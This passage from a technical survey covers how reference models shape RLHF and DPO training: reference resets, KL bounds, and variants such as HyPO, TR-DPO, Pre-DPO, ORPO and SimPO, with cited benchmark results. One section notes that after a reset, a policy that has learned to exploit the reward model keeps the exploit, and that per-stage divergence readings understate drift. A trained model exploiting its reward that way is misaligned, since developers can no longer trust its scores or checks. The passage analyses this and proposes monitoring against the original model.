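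Resets make a much stronger penalty possible. At β = 1, the optimum of the first stage in the small example gives the best response 22% of the time, slightly more than at the start. Each further stage raises the best response's odds against the runner-up by about 5%, and after 100 stages, each solved to its optimum, its probability is 98%. A single run against the base model at β = 0.01 has the same optimum, but it may pass through policies that almost never give the best response. With resets, each stage has a closer target that is easier to reach, and none of these targets makes the best response rarer.

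If every stage is solved exactly, the average reward after t stages is within β ln(C)/t of the maximum, where C is the base model's coverage. Even for a base model that succeeds about once in a million samples, ln(C) is only 13.8. In a simulation with exact gradients, a version of PPO that reset its reference every 100 steps improved steadily, while training with a fixed reference got stuck for a long time.

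Real training solves each stage only approximately. The theorem that allows for this requires each stage to finish within about 0.00000006 nats of its target when C = 5 and there are 100 stages. This is a sufficient condition, so less precision may be enough, but many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch. The full guarantees also assume a simplified model that adjusts fixed features, whereas real training changes the whole network. Finally, the theory describes what happens as ε becomes very small. At ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, the exponential term for a fixed reference is about 22,000, while the guarantee for resets grows as 1/ε³, which is a million. The formulas therefore don't establish which method is faster at moderate accuracy.

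### Which explanation is right?

Both accounts could be true, but they imply different benefits. If resets work by keeping the reward model accurate, they should raise true quality more than the measured reward and help little when the reward is already correct. If resets work by preserving coverage, they should raise the measured reward itself, even when a perfect checker supplies the reward.

The summarisation results favour the first account. At similar scores from the training reward model, the policy trained with resets had a much higher gold score, and coverage collapse doesn't explain a gap between the two scores. Pan and colleagues' results fit the second account better, because resets increased a reward based on checked answers, but loosening the penalty might have done the same. The β schedule doesn't help to decide between the accounts, since both give a reason to prefer a nearby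 reference to a distant one with a weaker penalty.

A more decisive experiment would repeat the summarisation runs with the gold model as the training reward. The reward would then be correct by definition, so any remaining advantage of resets couldn't come from a more accurate reward model. Researchers could also collect some of the starting model's best responses before training and track their probabilities at every checkpoint. In a coverage collapse, these probabilities would fall while the reward rose, and resets would prevent the fall. If they never fell, Huang and colleagues' explanation wouldn't apply to that run, however well resets performed. Any such test should leave the optimiser's state unchanged or restart it in both groups.

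### What resets give up

A fixed reference limits how far the policy will eventually move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference is at most 1/β. If the reference is reset to the current policy after each stage, and each stage reaches its optimum, the limit on divergence from the original reference is k/β after k stages, which grows without bound as the resets continue. How much this matters depends on β. At ProRL's value of 0.0001, even the limit with a fixed reference is 10,000 nats, far too high to rule out any particular behaviour.

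The divergence that developers normally monitor also becomes misleading. In Pan and colleagues' runs, it dropped to about zero at each reset, although the policy hadn't changed. Adding up the divergences from all the stages doesn't give the total divergence from the original model. Suppose the original model gives some response one time in a million, the response's reward is 1 higher than any other's, and β is 0.2.

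| Solved stages | Probability of the response | Divergence from the latest reference | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 3 | 77% | 2.4 nats | 10.0 nats |

The distances from the three stages add up to about 2.5 nats, a quarter of the real distance. With a fixed reference and the same β, the response's probability would have stayed at 0.015%. That is a loss if the response is a good solution, but a useful safeguard if the reward model has scored it too highly.

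If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model before the reference is reset to the current policy, the new reference includes the exploit, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it. A developer who relies on the reference because people have checked its behaviour would need to check each new one.

A developer can keep the original model for measurement while using a newer one for the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did this when they plotted gold scores against the divergence from the initial model. Running the original model on a sample of responses every few hundred steps would take little compute, and the developer could stop training or return to an earlier checkpoint when the total divergence passed a chosen limit.

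## How does the reference steer learning in DPO?

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the reference usually supplies the policy's starting weights. Beyond that, it affects training only by changing how strongly the policy learns from each preference pair. The KL term in reinforcement learning penalises the policy when its own responses diverge from the reference's, but DPO can't do this because it generates no new responses.

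### From the optimal policy to the loss

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty turns rewards into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. Four log-probabilities remain, and they form two margins. The policy's margin, Δ_θ, is its log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference. Writing Δ* for the optimal policy's margin, we get

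r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) = β(Δ* − Δ_ref)

The Bradley–Terry model converts this reward difference into the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response. DPO puts the policy in training in place of the optimal policy and maximises the probability of the labels, which gives each pair the loss

L = −log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref))

### How much each pair counts

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so the gradient of the loss is

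∇L = −β · σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) · ∇Δ_θ

Each pair's gradient update pushes its own margin Δ_θ upwards. Because the reference is frozen, Δ_ref enters the update only through the pair's weight, σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)).

According to *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), the widely used training libraries LLaMA-Factory and TRL by default use a frozen copy of the policy from the start of DPO as the reference. The policy and reference margins are therefore equal at first, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however badly the model ranks it. After that, the weight depends on how far the policy's margin has moved, not on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly.

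*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1. The reference has a margin of −3, so it makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. Training has raised the policy's margin to −1. The rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely, but the pair's weight has fallen to σ(−2), or about 0.119. By the time the two responses are equally likely, the weight is only 0.047. The paper calls this early drop in weight premature satisfaction.

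The example makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because developers rarely use β = 1. The same pair would still have a weight of 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.495 at β = 0.01. With these settings, the weight falls substantially only when margins move by tens or hundreds of nats. Margins can move that much when the two responses are long, because a margin sums differences over every token in both.

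A low weight is not always a mistake. If 70% of people prefer the chosen response, the optimal margin is Δ_ref + 0.85/β. For a reference margin of −3, that is −2.15 at β = 1 and +5.5 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the optimal policy still favors the rejected response, because the reference acts as a prior and the labels are only weak evidence against it. Calling the fall in weight "premature" assumes that the policy should favor the chosen response whatever the reference's odds were.

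### Why training rarely reverses the reference's rankings

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. The paper calculated that a perfectly optimised policy with the same references would rank 93% to 99% correctly, at the median of the β values tried.

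They then trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked how the models ranked individual pairs. When the validation loss of Pythia 2.8B was at its lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it originally ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had started to overfit.

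The more strongly the reference favors the rejected response, the further the loss must fall before the policy reverses that ranking. If the reference's log-probability is higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss is at or below −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.55 for a pair with c = 3, which is easy to reach, but to 0.007 for a pair with c = 50.

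Length explains part of the low accuracy. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their log-probability, so a model can rank a pair incorrectly without favouring the worse answer. When Chen and colleagues averaged log-probabilities per token, the four models scored 53% to 54%. These scores are still poor, but they suggest that many of the rankings DPO failed to reverse had little to do with quality. Chen and colleagues also don't recommend using ranking accuracy to measure model quality.

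### Ignoring the reference where it disagrees with the label

One response to this problem is to use a better reference. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on the roughly 61,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B. These were the base model, an SFT model and a model further trained with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference. Stronger references ranked fewer pairs wrongly, but even the SimPO-trained model gave the rejected response more probability in about 45% of pairs. These margins were not adjusted for length either.

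Their alternative, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref in the loss with max(0, Δ_ref). The loss stays the same for pairs the reference ranks correctly, and for other pairs it is computed as if the reference were neutral. In the example above, the pair's weight rises from 0.119 to 0.73 and stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

In a comparison that changed nothing else, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, against 55.9% for DPO, and a judge preferred its responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time. For the main benchmark results, Yuan and colleagues also used the SimPO-trained model as the reference and required a larger margin on every pair. Their results for Llama-3-8B, starting from an SFT model, let readers separate the effects of the three changes. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with and without a correction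 for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO plus supervised training on chosen responses | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| HyPO, clipped reference margin only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| HyPO with larger required margin | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| HyPO with SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| HyPO with both additions | 34.7% | 33.6% |
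| SimPO | 30.7% | 26.2% |

The full method beats DPO by 10.4 points on the length-controlled measure. Clipping alone provides 4.5 of those points, which isn't enough to beat SimPO, and the SimPO-trained reference adds about as much. The table has no result for ordinary DPO with that reference, so we can't tell how much clipping contributes once the reference is better.

The full HyPO method scored an average of 41% higher than DPO, in relative terms, across two model families, each with an SFT and an instruction-tuned starting model. It also beat DPO on a 12-billion-parameter model, on Qwen2.5-7B and on a different preference dataset. Yuan and colleagues report no extra loss of general ability, and HyPO had the best average over six other benchmarks in three of the four main settings. However, on GSM8K school mathematics, it scored below the starting model in all four settings and below DPO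 in three.

HyPO relies on the labels being right. If a labeller made a mistake and the reference correctly disagrees, HyPO trains harder on the mistake than DPO would, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. This could matter a good deal with data as noisy as Slocum and colleagues used.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of pairs that the policy gets wrong. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7%, while a version that emphasised those pairs did worse than DPO. The apparent conflict with HyPO comes from different meanings of "wrong". In FocalPO, a pair is wrong when Δ_θ is below Δ_ref, meaning that training has moved the margin in the wrong direction. The pair in Yuan and colleagues' example is right by this standard, and FocalPO would leave its weight almost unchanged.

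FocalPO's comparison of its two versions is also uneven. The version that favoured correct pairs multiplied the loss by p^0.05, where p is the probability that the policy and reference together assign to the label. This reduces the loss by only 3% when p = 0.5. The version that favoured incorrect pairs multiplied the loss by 1 − p, which halves it when p = 0.5 and nearly removes it when p is close to 1. The second version may have done worse because it changed the loss far more.

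### When another model wrote the preference data

In DPO's original procedure, the reference model generates both responses, but they can come from any source because the link between rewards and margins holds for any two responses. However, a finite dataset covers very few of the possible responses, and what the policy learns is more likely to carry over to its own outputs if the training responses resemble them.

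Rafailov and colleagues departed from the procedure in two of their three tasks. Their summarisation pairs came from a different, similarly trained SFT model, and their dialogue pairs came from a large model they couldn't identify. For dialogue, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen responses, as they advise, and used the result as the reference. DPO was the only computationally efficient method in their comparison to produce answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen responses.

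*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) suggests that this kind of adaptation can matter a lot. On programming problems, DPO solved 0.24% within five attempts with the pretrained Codellama-13B as its reference, and 12.8% with a fine-tuned version closer to the preference data. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively. On a safety dataset, a closer reference raised DPO's share of safe responses from 55.4% to 71.8%, while PPO exceeded 99% with either. The policy usually starts from the same model as the reference, so these tests probably changed the starting point too. But PPO's 13.8% shows that the pretrained Codellama could learn the task, so a weak starting point can't fully explain DPO's 0.24%.

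A theorem from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain why the source matters. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

DPO therefore amplifies any difference between chosen and rejected responses, including differences that the labellers didn't care about. Suppose a response is twice as common among the chosen ones because a stronger model wrote most of them and tends to phrase things that way. At β = 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, relative to a response that is equally common in both groups. When one model writes both responses, its habits appear in both, so the remaining differences are more likely to reflect what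 the labellers wanted.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds a related problem that more data can't solve. In its example with three responses, DPO has unlimited preference data on every pair and minimises its loss exactly, but the policy can move in the right direction, the wrong direction or not at all, depending on how often each pair appears. A policy with limited flexibility can't fit all the comparisons, so minimising the loss favours the common ones.

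At the start of training, a pair's weight is normally 0.5, even if the reference would almost never write the chosen response. *P²-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for models that process images, argues that the gradient vanishes for such responses. This common worry about outside data is overstated because, like Cha and Cho's learning trap, it doesn't apply at the start. Later in training, though, the weight can shrink while the policy would still almost never write the chosen response. If the reference gives that response a probability of 10^−20 and training raises it to 10^−10 while the rejected response's probability stays the same, the weight at β = 0.1 drops to about 0.09.

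Later experiments show that data from other models can be better than the policy's own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two data sources for three models, using the same prompts and automatic labeller. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Before DPO | Other models' responses | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
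| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr scored 20.8% after a first round of training on other models' responses. A second round on its own responses raised the score to 33.3%, while a second round on other models' responses raised it only to 23.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied data first and high-quality data later. The results also fit the simpler explanation that a weak model's own responses match the reference but include few worth learning from.

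Pan and colleagues likewise found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more than where they came from. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, on UltraFeedback prompts. When the rejected response was always the worst available, better chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best available, changing the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. Mixing in 10% of responses from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

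*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained the same Tülu model on pairs written entirely by small, weak models. With chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it performed as well on average as it did when trained on Tülu 3's own preference data, whose chosen responses were much better. Pan and colleagues' theorem allows for this, because the ratio of chosen to rejected responses can move the model in a useful direction even when both are poor. The two sets of results may also differ because they measured different things. In Pan and colleagues' tests, better chosen responses added more than 10 points on open-ended chat but only about one on school mathematics.

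Together, these results show that a close match between the reference and the data is useful but not essential. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this match as a setting to tune. For each algorithm, it tests training with and without first fine-tuning on the chosen responses, using either the original pairs or new ones written by the model. Rafailov and colleagues' advice covers only one of these combinations.

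### What the reference term prevents

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, argues that a loss without the reference could reward the policy for preferences it already had. If the starting model's margin on a pair is +5 and β = 1, such a loss would give the pair a starting weight of 0.007 and barely train on it. DPO gives the pair a starting weight of 0.5 and trains the policy to favour the chosen response more than it did before.

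The reference also cancels much of the effect of length. Suppose the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and each token lowers its log-probability by about 1. Without the reference, the pair would have a weight close to 1 at β = 0.1, and training would push hard towards the longer text. HyPO removes this correction for exactly the pairs in which length makes the chosen response look unlikely. That may explain why, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the full method raised the raw win rate by 16.5 points over DPO but the length-controlled rate by only 3.8. The other three settings showed no such gap.

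As a pair's margin moves away from the reference's, its weight shrinks, which limits how much any one pair can change the model. At β = 0.1, the weight falls below 1% after a move of about 46 nats. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that this limit is useful. When they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but once the model's parameters had moved far from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. When they multiplied the reference's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, the two measures agreed better at higher values. Reversing more of the reference's rankings therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better model, which is a reason for caution about methods designed to reverse more of them.

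Rafailov and colleagues also found that the model could degenerate if they removed the pair weights. This supports having some weight that shrinks as the policy learns a pair, but a loss without a reference can also include such a weight.

The protection against drift has a large gap, because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the chosen one to −110 and the rejected one to −130. The margin has improved by 20, so the loss has fallen, even though the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. *DPO-Shift* (2025) observed that DPO lowers the probabilities of both responses, and Lambert lists this among DPO's main weaknesses.

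The lost probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO that addresses this problem more directly. Removing the reference wouldn't solve this problem, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) warns that doing so creates an imbalance between chosen and rejected responses.

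## What happens when DPO's reference is replaced or removed?

In ordinary DPO the reference is a copy of the starting policy, so every preference pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A different reference changes the weights from the first step. Suppose that β is 1, the policy's margin on a pair is −1 and the new reference's margin is +2. The pair's weight is then

σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)) = σ(3) = 0.95

If the reference's margin were −4 instead, the weight would be 0.05, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the pair. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the reference favours the chosen response more strongly than the policy does. At β = 0.01 the two weights would be 0.51 and 0.49, so with a small β the new reference matters only if the margins differ by about 100 nats.

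Changing the reference also changes the optimal policy. The optimal margin is the reference's margin, Δ_ref, plus a term for the labels that shrinks as β grows, so with a large β the optimal policy roughly copies the reference's margins. This achieves nothing when the reference is the starting model, but it could help when the reference is a better model. We should therefore expect the best β to be higher with a better reference.

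### Stronger references

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the Llama 2-based Tulu-2-7B, on the 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. They tried three references for each: the SFT model itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Before DPO, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 7.57% on AlpacaEval 2, and Tulu had 8.50%. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 20.55% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.40%.

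| β | Mistral, own reference | Mistral, Mistral-v0.2 | Mistral, Llama-3 | Tulu, own reference | Tulu, Mistral-v0.2 | Tulu, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | 20.25 | 9.59 | – | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | – | – | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | – | – | 10.46 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
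| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

With their own references, both models did best at a β well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used, but setting it slightly too low made them worse. When β fell from 0.01 to 0.005, the share of held-out pairs that Mistral ranked correctly rose from 60% to 70%, but its win rate fell by almost 4 points. At 0.005, Tulu stopped producing usable text. Liu and colleagues found that a small β let the probabilities of a few tokens change enormously. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, so the outputs grew longer.

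Mistral gained 4 points when Mistral-v0.2 replaced a copy of itself as the reference, and Tulu gained 0.7 with Llama-3 as the reference. In both cases the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times higher than with the model's own copy, as we would expect if the policy was learning from the reference's margins. Mistral's best score was 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55. Some of the gain probably came from copying a better model rather than from making better use of the labels.

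The other two replacements didn't help. Llama-3 was by far the strongest model in the experiment, but Mistral reached only 15.37 with Llama-3 as its reference. Tulu's best score with Mistral-v0.2 as its reference was 7.85, lower than its score before training, and the three runs with β at 0.1 or below degenerated.

### Does similarity explain the pattern?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the policy. They note that Mistral and Mistral-v0.2 come from the same base model, and that Tulu and Llama-3 both belong to the Llama family.

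This explanation rests on four pairings, and even if family made no difference, both policies would do better with their own relative about a quarter of the time. The differences are also small. Liu and colleagues give no error bars, but models with similar scores have standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8 points in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024). Tulu's gain of 0.7 with Llama-3 and Mistral's loss of 0.9 could easily be chance. Only the two results with Mistral-v0.2 stand out.

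It is also a stretch to call Tulu and Llama-3 similar. Llama-3-70B is ten times larger, belongs to a later generation and divides text into different tokens. (DPO can still use it, because the loss needs only each response's total log-probability.)

A result in Liu and colleagues' appendix fits the explanation poorly. They trained the original Mistral again, this time using the Mistral model that DPO had already trained as the reference. This reference scored 16.24, more than twice the SFT model's score, and was about as similar to the SFT model as a stronger model could be. The best result was 16.75, at β = 1, and the other four values of β gave scores between 14.80 and 15.20. Allowing for noise, a strong, closely related reference did no better than a copy of the SFT model.

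Liu and colleagues say that the similarity of two models is hard to measure because estimates of the KL divergence between them are noisy. Comparing the two models' margins on the training pairs would take less compute, since DPO computes these margins anyway. If the margins differ by much more than 1/β, most pairs start with gradient weights near 0 or 1, and nearly all of the gradient comes from a portion of the data. This might explain why Tulu and Mistral-v0.2 worked so badly together, and it would also apply to models from the same family.

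### Pre-DPO: training twice from the same start

In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a trained copy of the SFT model as the reference. They first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. They then return to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the first trained model as the "guiding" reference. A reference reset would instead continue training from the trained policy.

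At β = 0.05, a pair whose margin widened by 20 nats in the first run starts the second run with a weight of 0.73, while a pair whose margin shrank by 20 nats starts with 0.27. The second run therefore emphasises pairs that the model was able to learn in the first. Hybrid-DPO does nearly the opposite, because it raises the weight of pairs that the reference ranks wrongly.

Pan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and β for every method. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

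| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guided by DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guided by SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Pre-DPO's average gain was 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the average gain was 2.6 points, although Qwen2.5-7B guided by DPO fell from 33.1 to 32.6. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. Two epochs of ordinary DPO take about as much computation as Pre-DPO, but the two Llama models scored 11.0 and 35.2 with that training, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 with Pre-DPO.

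It is less clear that the guide works by weighting pairs better. Pan and colleagues show that the average weight at the end of training was higher with Pre-DPO than with DPO, and take this as a sign that the model used its data better. But a guide with wider margins raises the weights whether or not the pairs that gain weight are useful.

The theory of the optimal policy doesn't explain the gain either. As with reference resets, two runs that reach their optima at strengths β₁ and β₂ give the same result as one run against the SFT model at strength 1/(1/β₁ + 1/β₂). For the Qwen2.5-7B SFT model, the best values were 0.005 and 0.2, which combine to 0.0049. The optimal policy hardly changed, but the score rose from 24.8 to 27.4. The improvement must have come from the path training took, or from a first run that stopped well short of its optimum.

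Another experiment split UltraFeedback into two halves. On one half, DPO scored 11.6, a guide trained on that half raised this to 13.9, and a guide trained on the other half raised it to 12.9. On the second half, the corresponding scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8. Pan and colleagues conclude that guides work better on data they have seen. The guide trained on the same half did score higher than the other guide both times, but its gain over DPO was 2.3 points on one half and 0.2 on the other, so confidence in this conclusion would require more splits.

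### TR-DPO: updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues' method, Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), brings reference resets to DPO. A hard update resets the reference to the current policy every τ steps, while a soft update keeps the reference as a moving average, mixing in a fraction α of the policy's weights at each step.

TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, is meant to reduce overoptimisation, in which further training makes responses worse. As DPO proceeds, the pair weights shrink and the loss flattens. If the chosen responses have become less likely by then, the remaining gradient may be too weak to bring them back. A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy, which returns every weight to 0.5. In a small artificial problem, DPO moved probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data, while TR-DPO moved it away from them and towards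 the chosen ones.

When training started from an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 18.2% for DPO, 27.3% for soft updates and 27.7% for hard updates. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from the paper that introduced SimPO instead of training their own baseline. Yuan and colleagues got 24.3% from ordinary DPO in a similar set-up, which would reduce the advantage from about 9 points to about 3. When training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gains were also around 3 points, and hard updates didn't improve the Arena-Hard score.

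TR-DPO's results on older Pythia models were mixed. GPT-4 compared its responses with DPO's on 500 prompts for each combination of three model sizes, two tasks and two kinds of update. TR-DPO lost more comparisons than it won in 4 of the 12 cases, including both kinds of update for the largest model on summarisation. Most of the gaps between wins and losses were less than about 8 percentage points, so with 500 prompts they could be due to chance.

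There is better evidence that TR-DPO tolerates larger changes to the model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B at several values of β and had GPT-4 rate qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same when the trained model stayed close to the SFT model. As the model moved further away, DPO's ratings began to fall earlier, so lowering β couldn't match the effect of updating the reference. Ackermann and colleagues found a similar result when they reset the reference during reinforcement learning on summarisation.

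The soft updates are so fast that the reference is almost the current policy. At α = 0.8, the setting for the Llama models, the SFT model makes up only 0.03% of the reference's weights after five steps. The policy's and the reference's margins stay nearly equal and every pair keeps a weight close to 0.5, so the total change is limited mostly by the learning rate and the length of the run. This is surprising because Rafailov and colleagues saw a model degenerate without pair weights. It suggests that one well-tuned pass through the data may not need the reference to provide much protection.

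### Several references at once

A developer who can't decide between references could use all of them. With weights α_k that add up to 1, the combined penalty is

Σ_k α_k KL(π ‖ π_k) = E_{y∼π}[log π(y | x) − Σ_k α_k log π_k(y | x)]

A weighted sum of KL penalties towards several references equals, up to a constant, a single KL penalty towards their weighted geometric mean. The constant cancels in DPO, so the exact method only replaces the single reference's margin, Δ_ref, with the weighted average of the references' margins.

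Multi-Reference Preference Optimization (MRPO), an earlier method by Le and colleagues, uses an approximation that leads to a harmonic mean instead. If two equally weighted references assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 to a response, the geometric mean is 0.01 and the harmonic mean is 0.002. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest probability that any reference assigns to the response.

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, tested MRPO and a simpler method that sums a separate DPO loss for each reference. They designed four new ways to weight the references. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families, and measured the share of held-out pairs that the trained policy ranked correctly.

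The new weightings beat the original one, but on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, six of the seven references beat every mixture when used alone in DPO. On UltraFeedback, only one mixture did better than single references, and the error bars overlapped. The original weighting failed completely there, producing invalid gradients within five batches. It gives the most weight to references with the widest margins, whichever response they favour, and Phi-3, the worst single reference, was also the most overconfident.

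Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that one reference is enough and that it hardly matters which model is used, because the reference mainly serves to keep the text grammatical. A reference's own accuracy at ranking pairs correlated only weakly with the accuracy of the policy trained with it (0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback).

Their settings may explain much of this. They divided each log-probability by the response's length but kept β at 0.1, a typical value for DPO without that division. Even if a reference's margin differed from the policy's by a full nat per token, the pair's starting weight would be only 0.525, so nearly any reference would give nearly the same weights. The experiment is fair evidence against the mixtures it tested, which did not include the simple average of margins, but it is weak evidence that the choice of reference is unimportant.

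### What ORPO and SimPO use instead of a reference

Removing the reference from DPO leaves the loss −log σ(βΔ_θ). Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus. When Xiao and colleagues tried that objective in reinforcement learning, it produced incoherent text.

On Mistral-7B, this loss reached a win rate of 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and the model's responses were twice as long. It worked best at β = 100, which Liu and colleagues attribute to higher entropy preventing degeneration. Another possible explanation is that with such a large β, a pair has a weight of almost 1 while the policy ranks it wrongly and almost 0 once the ranking flips, so training stops before it can degrade the model much. The chosen response is longer in many of the wrongly ranked pairs, which would also explain why the model learned to write longer responses.

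Liu and colleagues also tried a partial replacement, in which the SFT model scores each response without the prompt. This reference can still correct for length and rare words, but not for how well the response fits the prompt. The win rate was 13.63, and the responses were only slightly longer than DPO's. Correcting for length therefore seems to require very little information from the reference, while including the prompt adds another 2.6 points to the win rate.

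*ORPO* (2024) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Its loss is

L = −log p(chosen) − c · log σ(log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)]), where odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

Here p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy assigns to a response's tokens, and c balances the two terms. The likelihood term, −log p(chosen), replaces the reference by keeping the chosen response probable, which DPO doesn't guarantee. ORPO uses odds because a plain ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model that hasn't yet learned the task.

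*SimPO* (2024) starts from an SFT model and replaces the reference with length normalisation and a fixed target margin γ:

L = −log σ(β · [log π_θ(chosen) / length − log π_θ(rejected) / length] − γ)

Each log-probability is divided by the length of its own response. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that this makes the reward agree with the likelihood the model uses to generate text, whereas in DPO the two often disagree.

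In this loss γ replaces DPO's βΔ_ref, so SimPO behaves like a length-normalised DPO whose reference has the same margin on every pair. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, which Pan and colleagues found best for two of their models, that margin is 0.48 nats per token. A pair starts with a weight of 0.85 if the policy's log-probability per token is 0.2 nats higher for the rejected response, and 0.67 if it is 0.2 nats higher for the chosen one. SimPO therefore initially gives more weight to pairs that the policy gets wrong, whereas DPO starts with equal weights on all pairs.

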